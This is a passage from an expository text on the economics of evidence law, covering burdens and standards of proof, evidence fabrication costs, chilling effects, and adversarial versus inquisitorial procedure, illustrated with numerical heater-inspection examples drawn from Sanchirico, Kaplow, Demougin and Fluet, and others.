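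Under the first schedule, the buyer always presents exactly what she has. Under the second, a buyer with a medium amount pays $2 for the genuine evidence and $2 more to fabricate the last level. The seller's incentive to perform is the same under both, because performing saves him $1.35. Under the first schedule, he expects to pay $1.80 if he breaks the contract and $0.45 if he performs. Under the second, he expects to pay $1.50 if he breaks it and $0.15 if he performs.

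If one seller in ten breaks the contract, buyers spend an average of about 29 cents per contract on evidence under the first schedule and 21 cents under the second, even though some buyers pay for fabrication under the second. Low evidence is common and almost as likely when the seller has performed as when he has breached, so paying buyers to present it gives him little extra incentive to perform. Medium evidence is ten times as likely after a breach as after performance, so it is more useful in court even if the buyer has to exaggerate it.

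The parties are willing to mislead the court because they care about what happens before the dispute. The example requires courts to apply whatever schedule the parties choose, which real courts may not do. Fabrication must also be expensive enough to deter a buyer with no evidence. If fabricating a level cost $1.50 instead of $2, she could invent a complete case for $4.50 and collect almost $5. Every buyer would then sue and win, and the seller would gain nothing by performing.

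### What the regulator has to know

The regulator in these models never observes a particular firm's behavior, but it must know what evidence typically costs careful and careless firms. Sanchirico thinks these typical costs are easier to learn than one firm's behavior, because a firm that answers an industry-wide survey knows that its answer is one of many and may never affect it. That argument is weaker if a trade association answers for all its members. They would benefit if the regulator overestimated the cost of forgery, since it would then accept evidence that they could fake.

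The regulator also has to hold the hearings. In the main example every firm complies, so each hearing costs a firm $20,000 and the regulator learns nothing it could not have predicted. Canceling the hearings would save money, but firms that expected this would stop complying. Like the filter for weak cases, the scheme works only if the regulator is committed to it.

The cost of forgery can also change after the regulator has set its rules. Suppose new technology lowers the cost of faking the presentation in the main example from $140,000 to $80,000. Faking it then costs only $60,000 more than presenting true evidence, which is less than the $100,000 cost of complying, so firms stop complying whatever the fine. The regulator could restore compliance by demanding two such presentations, which would cost honest firms $40,000 and dishonest ones $160,000, and raising the fine to $150,000. Honest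 firms would then spend twice as much on evidence as before.

If faking a presentation costs only $30,000, the regulator needs to require ten presentations to create the same $100,000 difference. Ten presentations would cost each honest firm $200,000, twice what it spends on complying. The fine would have to be at least $300,000, because otherwise a firm would do better to skip both compliance and the hearing. If a false presentation costs no more than a true one, requiring more presentations doesn't help, and the regulator has to rely on audits or on witnesses with nothing at stake.

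## Does putting the burden on the informed party make it behave better?

In Sanchirico's model, a court can make firms take care without finding out which of them did. So the best burden of proof may depend on whether the court wants to reach the right verdict about a past accident or to reduce the number of accidents.

Suppose the law requires makers to inspect the wiring of their heaters. Of every 1,000 makers that face a claim, 950 inspected and 50 did not. A maker that inspected can prove it 80 percent of the time, because some inspection logs go missing. If a maker did not inspect, the user can prove it 20 percent of the time, perhaps through a former employee. Evidence costs nothing, so everyone who has favorable evidence presents it. The court must decide who wins when neither side presents evidence, and the award is $100,000.

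| Burden on | Wrong verdicts per 1,000 claims | Maker that skipped inspection pays | Maker that inspected pays | Average saving from inspecting, per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 40 | 20% of the time | Never | $20,000 |
| Maker | 190 | Always | 20% of the time | $80,000 |

Putting the burden on the user gives far fewer wrong verdicts. Putting it on the maker gives four times the reason to inspect.

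The starting odds matter for reaching the correct verdict but not for encouraging care. Silence is four times as likely from a maker that skipped the inspection (80 percent) as from one that inspected (20 percent). A judge who wants the correct verdict multiplies that ratio by the starting odds of skipping, 50 to 950, and finds only a 17 percent chance that a silent maker skipped. But a maker deciding whether to inspect compares what will happen to it if it does and if it doesn't, and the number of other makers that inspect doesn't affect that comparison. To encourage care, the court should rule against the maker whenever the evidence, or its absence, is more likely after carelessness than after care. A judge who starts with even odds and applies the "more likely than not" standard does this. That fits the result in *Preponderance of Evidence* that this standard, with the ordinary rules on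 excluding evidence, gives people the strongest incentive to take care.

The count of wrong verdicts also assumes that 950 of the 1,000 makers keep inspecting. If the burden is on the user and inspection costs $50,000 per expected claim, they will stop. Once more than 237 makers skip inspection, putting the burden on the user, which looked more accurate, produces more wrong verdicts than putting it on the maker.

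### When the burden makes no difference to care

Under Hay and Spier's assumptions of shared, conclusive and cheap evidence, the burden does not affect care, as long as the legal standard is efficient, meaning that

cost of care < (chance of an accident without care − chance with care) × harm

Suppose a batch of heaters has a 10 percent chance of burning someone if the maker skips inspection and a 4 percent chance if it inspects. The harm would be $100,000, and inspection costs $5,000. Inspecting prevents $6,000 of expected harm, so requiring inspection is efficient.

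If the user has the burden, she will prove any carelessness. A maker that skips the inspection expects to pay 10 percent of $100,000, or $10,000, and a maker that inspects pays only the $5,000. If the maker has the burden, it must also pay to clear itself after an accident. It inspects if

cost of care + chance of an accident with care × cost of proof < chance of an accident without care × harm

With a proof cost of $20,000, the left side is $5,000 + $800 = $5,800, still well below $10,000.

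The inequality holds for any numbers that meet the assumptions. Because proof costs less than the harm, the left side is smaller than the cost of care plus the expected harm with care. That sum is smaller than the right side because care is efficient. In the example, the left side cannot exceed $9,000.

The careless maker's bill leaves this much room because it covers every accident, including those an inspection would not have prevented, which account for $4,000 of the $10,000.

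The burden can change behavior if the standard is inefficient. Suppose inspection costs $9,500 and still prevents only $6,000 of harm. A maker inspects when the user has the burden, because $9,500 is less than $10,000. When the maker has the burden, it does not inspect, because proof raises its total cost to $10,300. In this example, shifting the burden to the maker helps by discouraging a wasteful precaution. Hay and Spier make no claim about how much the burden affects actual conduct, but their choice of burden by litigation costs alone depends on it not changing conduct.

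### Paying only for the harm that carelessness caused

Gómez keeps all of their assumptions except the rule on damages. Some scholars, Gómez among them, think that courts in practice charge a careless person only for harm that care would have prevented. A maker that skips the inspection then expects to pay $6,000 instead of $10,000, and if it has the burden of proof it inspects only if

cost of care + chance of an accident with care × cost of proof < (chance without care − chance with care) × harm

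The maker now inspects only if its expected proof costs are below $1,000, a lower limit than before. If proof costs $20,000, the maker still inspects, because its expected cost is $5,800 with inspection and $6,000 without. If proof costs $30,000, the expected cost with inspection rises to $6,200, so the maker doesn't inspect. With the burden on the user, it would have inspected in both cases.

The problem is worse for dangerous activities. Suppose the accident rate is 20 percent with inspection and 26 percent without. Inspection still prevents $6,000 of harm and costs $5,000, but a careful maker now has five times as many accidents to defend. It will skip the inspection if proof costs more than $5,000, whereas the limit in the earlier example was $25,000. Gómez therefore has a second reason, besides the weakness of an accident as evidence, not to make people who run dangerous activities prove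 their care. The same reasoning applies to a victim who must prove that she was careful.

Strict liability avoids the problem. A maker that pays for every accident spends $25,000 per batch on inspections and compensation if it inspects and $26,000 if it doesn't, so it inspects, and nobody has to prove anything about care. The maker also has a reason to sell fewer dangerous heaters. Suppose each batch earns $15,000 before these costs. Under a negligence rule, a careful maker keeps about $10,000 per batch while its heaters do $20,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the batch loses money, so the maker stops producing it. Gómez gives a nuclear power station, where a leak is unlikely but catastrophic, as an example of an activity that needs this second effect.

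Like strict liability, a reversed burden makes a careful maker pay something for each accident, but only the cost of its defense. The two rules therefore have different effects, although European courts and commentators have often treated them as near substitutes. Strict liability also involves litigation. Gómez expects it to bring more claims, and courts would still have to decide which harms to attribute to the activity, a question similar to whether the maker took care.

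### Putting the burden on the opponent

In the first version of the example, inspecting saves the maker $10,000 in liability if the user has the burden of proof and $9,200 if the maker does. The saving is $800 smaller when the maker has the burden because only makers that took care pay to prove it. That difference is too small to change the maker's decision, but it favors putting the burden on the user.

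The main finding of Sanchirico's 2008 paper on primary activity is that when a dispute about evidence concerns what one party did beforehand, putting the burden on the other party has the greatest effect on incentives. He calls this counterintuitive, and it contradicts the maxim that the party with special access to the evidence should bear the burden, since people usually know their own conduct best.

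He also finds the pattern in existing law. In accident cases the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was careless, and the defendant typically must prove that the plaintiff was careless too. In contract cases each party must prove that the other did not perform.

The law fits Sanchirico's pattern well but not completely. According to Hay and Spier, the orthodox rule in the nineteenth century made plaintiffs prove their own care, and American courts had only partly moved away from it by 1997. A debtor must prove that he paid, and a warehouse must explain damaged goods, so each bears the burden on its own conduct. European traffic law departs further from the pattern. Parisi, Pi and Guerra (2022), in *Access to Evidence in Private International Law*, report that Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands require drivers to disprove negligence. They also report that Italy presumes both the injurer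 and the victim negligent, so each must prove his own care, which reverses Sanchirico's pattern on both sides of the case.

The pattern in American law also does little to show which explanation is right, because the cost rule too puts the burden on plaintiffs in ordinary cases, on the grounds that most defendants were careful. To tell the two apart, one could look for cases where carelessness is common and proof costs are equal. The cost rule would move the burden to the defendant in those cases, while Sanchirico's principle would leave it on the plaintiff.

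The inspection-log example shows a limit to the principle. The user could prove a skipped inspection only one time in five, and putting the burden on her cut the maker's incentive to inspect from $80,000 to $20,000. If she could never prove it, the maker would have no incentive to inspect.

### Whether anyone will sue

In Hay and Spier's model, a careless defendant always faces a lawsuit. Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2000), in *A Theory of Legal Presumptions*, study what happens when a lawsuit is so expensive that the plaintiff may not sue, and their results favor putting the burden on the informed party.

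In their model an owner hires a manager at a fixed wage and cannot see whether he works hard. If the project fails, she can pay a fee to sue him, and both then decide how much evidence to buy. As in Sanchirico's model of false evidence, a shirker pays more for his evidence than a hard worker does. The owner wins with probability

owner's evidence ÷ (owner's evidence + b × manager's evidence)

The number b represents the presumption. If b is zero, the owner always wins, and the larger b is, the more the court favors the manager. Because b is a weight on evidence, it corresponds only loosely to a duty to come forward with evidence. But when both sides present equal and very small amounts of evidence, the owner's chance of winning approaches 1 ÷ (1 + b), which works much like a default.

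Bernardo and Talley (1999), in *A Note on Presumptions with Sequential Litigation*, solve the version in which the owner presents her evidence first. Suppose damages are $100,000 and filing costs $25,000. A unit of evidence costs $1 for the owner or a manager who worked hard, and $2 for a manager who shirked. A project succeeds 90 percent of the time if the manager works hard and 10 percent if he shirks, and he would give up $10,000 to avoid the work. Their formulas give these results.

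| Weight on the manager's evidence (b) | Managers who work hard | Failed projects that lead to a lawsuit | Lawsuits per 1,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| 1.2 | 97% | 14% | 18 |
| 1.5 | 88% | 15% | 29 |
| 1.8 | 66% | 16% | 59 |
| Above 2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

When the weight is below 1, the owner sues after every failure, so every manager works hard. Every manager who is sued has therefore done nothing wrong, yet he loses more than half the time. When the weight is above 2, suing is never worthwhile for the owner, so no manager works hard.

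At weights between 1 and 2, the number of lawsuits rises as the law becomes more favorable to managers. Managers shirk more when the law protects them more, so a failure is stronger evidence of shirking and owners are more willing to sue over it. Owners win exactly half of their lawsuits throughout this range, so a legislature could not detect the effect of changing the weight from win rates alone.

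Bernardo and colleagues find that the best presumption balances the loss from managers' shirking against the cost of litigation, so they do not recommend the strongest presumption against managers. They apply the model to a 1995 American statute on securities lawsuits and to the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to the decisions of company directors.

### Discovery and the decision to keep evidence

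The models so far assume that evidence of care exists. Parisi and colleagues ask whether a driver will buy a dashboard camera, which could clear or convict him after an accident. His decision depends on the burden of proof and on discovery, since footage that the other side can demand is a risk to a careless driver.

In their invented example, the camera costs $1,000 and an accident causes $10,000 in harm. The next table shows their calculation of the driver's net gain from the camera. The last two columns, derived from their figures, show how much more likely a careless driver is to be liable than a careful one.

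| Burden on | Can the victim demand the footage? | Driver's gain from a camera | Gap without a camera | Gap with a camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Yes | −$4,000 | 20 points | 70 points |
| Victim | No | $0 | 20 points | 30 points |
| Driver | Yes | $0 | 20 points | 70 points |
| Driver | No | $2,000 | 20 points | 50 points |

The first row resembles American law, where drivers have no reason to buy a camera, and the last resembles European law, where they do. In the middle rows, the burden and the discovery rule offset each other, so the driver is indifferent about buying one. Parisi and colleagues call these rules misaligned, and argue that the resulting loss of evidence leads to more mistaken verdicts, which give people less reason to take care.

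The gaps support the last step. A driver without a camera has a $2,000 incentive to drive carefully under every rule, and a camera always increases it. But the figures don't show that matching rules are better in general, because the American pair matches and drivers don't buy cameras under it. The largest gap that a driver might accept comes from a mismatch, with the burden on the driver and the footage open to the victim. That gap isn't achieved because discovery removes his reason to buy the camera.

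Parisi and colleagues assume that half of the drivers in accidents were careless but leave this out of the calculation. Including it removes the exact indifference in the middle rows. The driver then loses $500 in both, and only the European pair leads drivers to install cameras. The ranking of the four rules stays the same.

They also report that in 2021 almost all European car insurers encouraged policyholders to install cameras and no American insurer did. That fits the theory, though other differences between the two markets could explain it.

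This problem arises in practice when an American court hears a case about a European accident. If the court applies the European burden of proof as part of the foreign law but its own discovery rules as part of its procedure, the driver bears the burden and the other side can also obtain the footage. Parisi and colleagues therefore want American courts to treat the burden as procedure and apply the American rule.

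### The assumptions that decide it

Most of the disagreement comes down to how often each side can prove its case and what proof costs. Suppose that the user can prove a maker's carelessness in a fraction v of cases, and a careful maker can prove its care in a fraction m, at a cost. If the careful and the careless face the same number of claims, taking care saves the maker, per claim,

v × award, if the user has the burden

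m × (award − maker's cost of proof), if the maker has it

When both sides can always prove the truth (v = m = 1), as Hay and Spier assume, putting the burden on the user gives the maker a stronger incentive to take care, by the amount of the maker's proof cost. Sanchirico found the same ranking. But if the user can prove her case only one time in five, the award is $100,000 and proof costs the maker $20,000, then putting the burden on the maker gives the stronger incentive as long as careful makers can prove their care more than a quarter of the time.

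Forgery weakens that case. Suppose a careful maker can always prove its care for $20,000, but a careless one can fake the proof for $60,000. When the maker bears the burden, taking care saves it only $40,000 per claim, so the burden should be on the user if she can prove carelessness more than 40 percent of the time.

The comparison also assumes that the user sues whenever she expects to win. If she has the burden and suing costs her more than she expects to recover, she won't sue, whatever she could have proved. The threat of a suit then gives the other party no incentive to behave well. This is why a presumption against the manager makes him work harder in the model by Bernardo and colleagues.

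v and m depend on the rules themselves. A maker that has the burden will keep its inspection logs more carefully, which raises m. Discovery lets the user demand those logs, which raises v and can remove the reason for shifting the burden. But a maker that has no burden and expects to hand over its logs has little reason to write them, and without logs neither side can prove anything.

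## How strong should the evidence have to be?

The inspection logs in the last example settled the question whenever somebody could produce them. Most evidence only makes carelessness more or less likely, so the verdict also depends on the standard of proof. In American civil cases, that standard is usually a preponderance of the evidence, meaning a probability above 50 percent.

### Counting errors

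Suppose a judge has heard the evidence and puts the probability that the maker was careless at p. A verdict for the user is then wrong with probability 1 − p, and a verdict for the maker is wrong with probability p. If a wrongful award costs society A and a wrongful denial costs B, ruling for the user has the lower expected cost when

p × B > (1 − p) × A, which means p > A ÷ (A + B)

If a wrongful award and a wrongful denial are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. This threshold also produces the fewest errors. If 100 claims each have a 60 percent chance of being true, ruling for every claimant produces about 40 errors, and ruling against every claimant produces about 60. If a wrongful award were nine times as bad as a wrongful denial, the threshold would be 90 percent.

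Courts and textbooks usually defend the preponderance standard by asserting that the two errors are equally bad, as Justice Harlan did in an often-repeated passage from a 1970 Supreme Court case. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow compares this with medicine, where no doctor would operate on every patient who is 51 percent likely to be ill without asking how much the operation helps the sick and harms the healthy.

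A and B are harder for a court to estimate than for a doctor, because much of the harm from a wrong verdict comes from its effect on people who have not yet been sued, and that effect depends on the standard of proof itself.

### The standard that gives the most reason to take care

Demougin and Fluet look for the standard of proof that gives people the strongest incentive to take care when damages cannot exceed the harm. Suppose that every claim in the heater case produces one of four bodies of evidence and that the award is $100,000.

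| Evidence before the court | Chance if the maker inspected | Chance if it skipped inspection | Likelihood ratio | Gap if the maker is liable on this evidence and anything stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete inspection log | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 0 points |
| Log with gaps | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 40 points |
| No log | 15% | 30% | 2 | 50 points |
| Former employee testifies that nobody inspected | 5% | 40% | 8 | 35 points |

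The gap is a careless maker's chance of being held liable minus a careful maker's. If only the employee's testimony leads to liability, those chances are 40 and 5 percent, so the gap is 35 points. If a missing log is also enough, the chances are 70 and 20 percent, and the gap widens to 50 points. If an incomplete log is enough too, the chances are 90 and 50 percent, and the gap narrows to 40 points.

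A maker inspects if

cost of inspection per claim < award × sum of [prob(evidence given skipping) − prob(evidence given inspecting)]

where the sum covers every body of evidence on which the court imposes liability. The term in brackets is positive when the likelihood ratio is above one and negative when it is below one. The sum is therefore largest if the court imposes liability whenever the ratio exceeds one, and never otherwise. In the table that means liability for a missing log or the employee's testimony, which gives the maker a $50,000 reason to inspect.

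Larger damages could make up for a weaker rule. To persuade every maker whose inspection costs less than $100,000 per claim to inspect, damages would have to be $200,000 with a gap of 50 points and about $286,000 with a gap of 35. So the likelihood-ratio rule also requires the smallest damages for a given amount of care. In *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, Demougin and Fluet give two reasons to prefer small damages: defendants may be unable to pay large ones, and the threat of them makes activities such as becoming a doctor more expensive.

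### Ignoring the base rate

A judge following this rule under the preponderance standard has to start with even odds, as the legal scholar and judge Richard Posner recommended. Using the real odds could remove the incentive to inspect.

Suppose the court knows that the maker belongs to a group of firms with good reputations, of which 19 in 20 inspect. The odds of carelessness start at 1 to 19, and even the employee's testimony raises them only to 8 to 19, a probability of 30 percent, so these firms never lose. If the maker instead belongs to a group with bad reputations, of which 19 in 20 skip inspection, the odds start at 19 to 1. Even a complete log lowers them only to 3.8 to 1, a probability of 79 percent, so these firms always lose. Inspecting therefore saves neither group any money in court.

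Demougin and Fluet use this reasoning to justify the rules that keep evidence of a defendant's character or past conduct out of a trial. They also apply it to a well-known puzzle. Of 1,000 people at a concert, 600 got in without paying, and no ticket stubs survive. Anyone picked at random is 60 percent likely to be a gate-crasher, but the organizer cannot win on that basis under Demougin and Fluet's rules, because holding everyone liable would give nobody a reason to buy a ticket.

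As in the earlier comparison of burdens, the stronger incentive can come with more wrong verdicts. Demougin and Fluet can accept this because they assume that wrong verdicts do not matter in themselves.

Demougin and Fluet (2005), in *Deterrence versus judicial error*, argue that the common-law standard, preponderance of the evidence, suits a legal system whose main aim is to create good incentives. Courts in civil-law countries, such as France and Germany, require a higher but less precise degree of certainty, which may reflect more concern about mistaken verdicts themselves. Deffains and Fluet (2012) find that when a verdict affects people's reputations, a standard stricter than preponderance produces the most care.

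### When the court also needs a burden of proof

The table assumes that the court sees all the evidence. In *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, both sides hold part of the evidence, and each has only some chance of being able to show the rest. The court therefore has to interpret silence, as Shin's arbitrator does. The likelihood-ratio rule is still best if the court counts silence as evidence.

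In one of the paper's numerical examples, the partial evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, meaning it is slightly more likely if the defendant took care. The plaintiff can show the rest of the evidence in 80 percent of cases and the defendant in 60 percent, so silence counts against the plaintiff and lowers the ratio to about 0.65. The plaintiff should therefore have the burden of proof. By the paper's figures, this rule widens the gap between careless and careful defendants by about 11 points.

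As in the earlier heater examples, there is a second equilibrium, in which everyone expects the plaintiff to win on the partial evidence alone. The likelihood ratio after silence is then about 1.24, so the judge is right to rule for the plaintiff. This equilibrium adds only about 7 points to the gap.

A legislature or higher court can rule out the worse equilibrium by instructing courts that plaintiffs in such cases have the burden of proof. Demougin and Fluet find that courts need this instruction when both parties are likely to have further evidence. When neither party is likely to have more, judges take the partial evidence almost at face value, and there is only one equilibrium.

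An instruction covers a whole class of cases and will be wrong for some of them. A judge who knows the details of the case can do better by announcing how she will rule if she hears nothing more. German judges may give parties this kind of warning, which goes into the record and is therefore hard to ignore later. If the announcement binds the judge, the only equilibrium is the efficient one.

### Chilling harmless activity

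In Demougin and Fluet's model, the defendant chooses how careful to be but not whether to give up the activity. A real maker that inspects its heaters but still expects to lose a fifth of its cases may stop selling heaters. This effect, called chilling, is central to the model in Kaplow's *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (2012).

Kaplow considers two groups of people. Members of one group can do something that benefits them and harms others. Members of the other can do something harmless that looks similar. Each person acts if the benefit to him exceeds the expected penalty, which is

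chance of being examined × chance of being found liable × size of the penalty

Accepting slightly weaker evidence raises the expected penalty for both groups. At the best threshold, the gains and losses from a small change are equal:

harmful acts prevented × (harm − benefit to the person who acts) = harmless acts lost × benefit to the person who acts

Weaker proof requirements discourage more harmful acts, but they can also discourage harmless ones. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow illustrates this tradeoff with an act that causes harm of 300. Weaker requirements raise the expected penalty for it from 100 to 110. The people who now refrain would have gained about 105 each, so society gains about 195 for every harmful act prevented. If the expected penalty for a harmless act rises from 10 to 12, society loses about 11 for each one discouraged. The change is therefore worthwhile if it discourages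 fewer than about 18 harmless acts for every harmful one.

The best threshold can be far from 50 percent. Suppose 100 firms can sell heaters only if they don't inspect them, and each firm's heaters would do $200,000 of harm. Another 1,000 firms always inspect, and their heaters do no harm. In both groups, the firms' profits are spread evenly between zero and $100,000. A regulator examines every firm that sells heaters, sees one of the four bodies of evidence in the earlier table for each, and can impose a $100,000 penalty.

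| The regulator penalizes | Harmful lines prevented | Harmless lines lost | Gain from deterrence | Cost of chilling | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Firms with testimony against them | 40 | 50 | $7.2 million | $0.1 million | $7.1 million |
| Also firms with no log | 70 | 200 | $11.6 million | $2.0 million | $9.6 million |
| Also firms whose logs have gaps | 90 | 500 | $14.0 million | $12.5 million | $1.5 million |
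| Everyone | 100 | 1,000 | $15.0 million | $50.0 million | −$35.0 million |

The regulator should penalize firms with no log. Under that rule, 30 harmful lines and 800 harmless ones are still on sale. Nine of the harmful lines and 120 of the harmless ones have no log, so a firm without a log is only 7 percent likely to have skipped inspection. A regulator that required a probability above 50 percent would never penalize anyone, because with no penalties all 1,100 firms would sell, and even a firm with testimony against it would be only 44 percent likely to have skipped inspection.

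The best rule depends on the number of harmless firms. If there were 4,000 of them, the regulator should act only on testimony, but if there were 100, it should also penalize firms whose logs have gaps.

The threshold can also be too low, even at 99 percent. Suppose 1,000 firms sell harmful lines and 100 sell harmless ones. Each harmful line earns its seller $150,000, so a $100,000 penalty deters none of the harmful firms. A firm with testimony against it is about 99 percent likely to have skipped inspection, but penalizing firms on that evidence prevents no harm and discourages a few harmless firms. In Kaplow's terms, the best rule is to penalize nobody or, if possible, to raise the penalty.

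Many people will object to the 7 percent rule because it penalizes 160 harmless firms and only 21 harmful ones. Kaplow's basic model treats a penalty as a transfer of money, so a wrongful penalty counts as a loss only if it stops somebody from doing something useful. Anyone who thinks that penalizing the innocent is bad in itself would want stronger evidence. But a higher threshold doesn't always reduce wrongful penalties. If the regulator penalized everyone, no harmless firm would sell heaters, so there would be no wrongful penalties. If it then spared firms with complete logs, 500 harmless firms would sell heaters and 250 of them would pay the penalty.

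Kaplow's result is consistent with Demougin and Fluet's. When Kaplow removes the harmless activity from his model and lets courts wrongly penalize people who refrain from the harmful act, the best threshold is again the one with the largest gap. He declines to call this the preponderance standard, because that standard normally concerns how probable it is that the defendant did wrong, and this rule ignores the base rate. In practice, the best threshold depends on whether people who fear a wrongful verdict can avoid it by giving up something useful. Drivers who need to get to work mostly can't, but surgeons can turn away risky patients.

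### Penalties and the rate of inspection

A regulator can get the same deterrence with stronger evidence if it raises the penalty. In the heater example, the expected penalty under the best rule is $70,000 for a firm that skips inspection (70 percent of $100,000) and $20,000 for a firm that inspects. If the regulator raises the penalty to $175,000 and acts only on testimony, the expected penalty for skipping inspection is still $70,000 (40 percent of $175,000), but for a firm that inspects it falls to $8,750. The cost of chilling falls from $2 million to about $0.4 million.

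Becker's theory of enforcement already favored high penalties because they let the state spend less on detection. Kaplow's argument adds a second reason, which applies even to minor offenses. Both arguments are limited by what offenders can pay. Kaplow acknowledges that his is also hard to reconcile with the common practice of giving small penalties for small offenses.

A regulator can also examine more firms instead of accepting weaker evidence. Suppose the regulator with the $175,000 penalty can afford to examine only four firms in seven. To keep the expected penalty for skipping inspection at $70,000, it has to penalize firms with no log as well, which raises the expected penalty for firms that inspect back to $20,000. Examining more firms adds cases that are as strong on average as the existing ones, whereas lowering the threshold adds only cases weaker than those already penalized. Unlike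 lowering the threshold, though, examining more firms costs money.

In this example, the regulator examines firms whether or not anything has gone wrong. Courts usually get involved after an accident, and Kaplow finds that this gives them two more reasons to accept weaker evidence. Deterring an accident also saves the cost of an investigation and removes one occasion for accusing somebody who did nothing wrong.

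The usual defense of the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, is that punishment is severe. Kaplow replies that wrongful acquittals are also more harmful when the crime is serious. If the harm, the benefits and the penalty all became ten times as large, both sides of his equation would grow tenfold and the best threshold would not change. If only the harm grew, the threshold should fall. Some existing rules do lower the threshold when more harm is at stake. Guerra et al. note that courts often accept less than a 50 percent probability when they grant a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a claimant from irreparable harm.

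For licenses and other decisions about future conduct, Kaplow recommends weighing the benefits and harms of approval, as a doctor does with a treatment.

### The standard changes what parties spend

In the models so far, the strength of the evidence has not depended on the standard. Rubinfeld and Sappington (1987), in *Efficient Awards and Standards of Proof in Judicial Proceedings*, study defendants who can spend money to signal their innocence. A stricter standard or a larger penalty changes how much they spend. The court chooses the standard and the penalty to minimize the losses from wrongful convictions, wrongful acquittals and the defendants' spending.

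To see how these choices interact, suppose 90 of 100 defendants are innocent and the penalty is $100,000. A favorable expert report costs an innocent defendant $10,000 and a guilty one $30,000.

| Reports required for acquittal | Guilty defendants acquitted | Total spending on reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $0 |
| 2 | 10 | $2.4 million |
| 4 | 0 | $3.6 million |

Requiring two reports is the worst choice. Guilty defendants would rather spend $60,000 than pay the penalty, so everyone buys the reports and the court learns nothing. Requiring four reports separates the guilty from the innocent, but it is worth the expense only if acquitting a guilty defendant costs society more than $360,000.

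A smaller penalty can help here. If it were $50,000, two reports would be enough to separate the groups, because a guilty defendant would not spend $60,000 to avoid the penalty. Innocent defendants would then spend $1.8 million instead of $3.6 million. In Kaplow's model, a larger penalty let the regulator demand stronger evidence at no cost to honest firms, because nobody paid for the evidence. When defendants do pay for it, a larger penalty leads guilty ones to spend more, and innocent ones must then spend more to distinguish themselves. A smaller penalty also deters fewer people, a loss that the three terms in Rubinfeld and Sappington's calculation omit.

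Litigation costs also complicate Demougin and Fluet's result. In *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, they suggest that counting these costs would justify a standard stricter than preponderance, because it would reduce the number of suits, though it would also lead people to take less care. If the court then put the burden on the defendant because his evidence was cheaper, and held him to the stricter standard, the number of suits could rise again. They doubt that any reasonably simple rule would be best once costs are included.

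### What courts can know

To find the best rule for heaters, the regulator needed to know how many firms of each kind there were, how much profit each would make, how much harm uninspected heaters did and how often each kind of evidence appeared. Real courts know almost none of this. In *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, Allen and Stein describe the cost of getting the information as "essentially, infinite" and conclude that nobody could adopt Kaplow's proposal.

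Kaplow concedes that the quantities are hard to find and vary from one area of law to another. He also argues that a court applying the preponderance standard literally needs nearly as much information, because it has to know the mix of harmful and harmless cases. That mix depends on how many people the law has already deterred from harmful acts or discouraged from harmless ones.

That reply works against judges who use real base rates, but not against Demougin and Fluet's version of the standard, which only requires jurors to judge whether the evidence is more typical of careful or careless people. They can often do that from ordinary experience.

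Lawmakers may also be able to use Kaplow's model without exact numbers, by asking whether harmless conduct in some field is common, valuable and easily mistaken for harmful conduct. For example, a company that cuts its prices may be trying to drive out rivals so that it can raise prices later, but usually it is just competing. American courts make plaintiffs meet demanding requirements in these antitrust cases, largely because they believe most of the accused companies did nothing wrong.

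Allen and Stein also object that deciding cases by likelihood ratios ignores how probable the claim was to begin with. This is a fair criticism if the purpose of a trial is to find out what the defendant did. Kaplow, like Demougin and Fluet, instead assumes that the purpose is to influence how people behave before any trial.

Allen and Stein also object that jurors don't calculate probabilities at all. Suppose the heater's user must prove both that the thermostat was faulty and that the fault caused her burn. If each point is 70 percent likely and they are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent. On the usual reading of the preponderance standard she loses, although she has made a good case on each point. According to Allen and Stein, jurors avoid this result by comparing her whole story with the maker's and choosing the one that better explains the evidence.

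The incentive calculations can still hold despite this objection, because a maker deciding whether to inspect cares how often juries find against careful and careless makers, not how jurors reach their verdicts. But adjusting the standard would be harder, because jurors who compare stories would have trouble following an instruction to find for the user when her story is only 7 percent likely to be true.

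A legislature can avoid asking them to. Allen and Stein argue that Kaplow overlooks how much the law already balances harms and benefits when it defines wrongful conduct. In the heater example, the law could make it an offense to sell heaters without keeping an inspection log. A missing log would then prove the offense, and the regulator could penalize the same firms under the ordinary standard of proof. Firms that inspect would also have a reason to take better care of their logs, so fewer of them would be penalized despite having inspected.

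## Should the parties or the decision-maker gather the evidence?

In the heater case, the judge waits for the user and the maker to present evidence. Lawyers call this an adversarial procedure, in which each side gathers its own evidence and chooses what to show. In an inquisitorial procedure, the decision-maker investigates, like the regulator who examined the heater makers and penalized them for missing logs.

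Real institutions mix the two. In an English or American trial, the plaintiff presents her evidence first, and the defendant can then ask the judge to end the trial because the plaintiff has not met her burden. The order also matters for reasons other than the cost of the evidence. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2020), in *The first and last word in debates*, find that neither side ever prefers to go first when both can call the same witnesses. In France and Germany, judges question the witnesses and decide whether to consult an expert, but the parties still supply most of the evidence in civil cases.

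### Paying for evidence only when it helps

Hay and Spier compare the two procedures by cost. In their model, the party with the burden pays for evidence only when it is in the right, but an investigator who does not know what the evidence shows has to pay every time. Leaving the burden on the plaintiff is therefore cheaper when

prob(X given Y) × plaintiff's cost < investigator's cost

where X is again the claim that the defendant was at fault and Y is what the court already knows. In the earlier example, where one heater in ten was defective, the user's expected cost was $3,000. A government engineer who could settle the question for $10,000 would cost more than three times as much on average, because he would also inspect the nine sound heaters. The engineer would be cheaper only if the user's cost of proof exceeded $100,000, which is the whole award.

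Shavell had made a similar point about appeals. Suppose 50 of 1,000 verdicts are mistaken and a review costs $5,000. Reviewing every verdict costs $5 million, while reviewing only the 50 that wronged parties appeal costs $250,000.

The saving depends on what the party knows. A user who cannot tell whether her heater is defective will either give up or, like an investigator, pay for proof in every case. Hay and Spier also acknowledge the common complaint that each side in an adversarial trial can confuse the issue with unreliable evidence. The party with the burden then has to pay to refute the other side's evidence, which raises the left side of the formula.

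### When the investigator knows just as much

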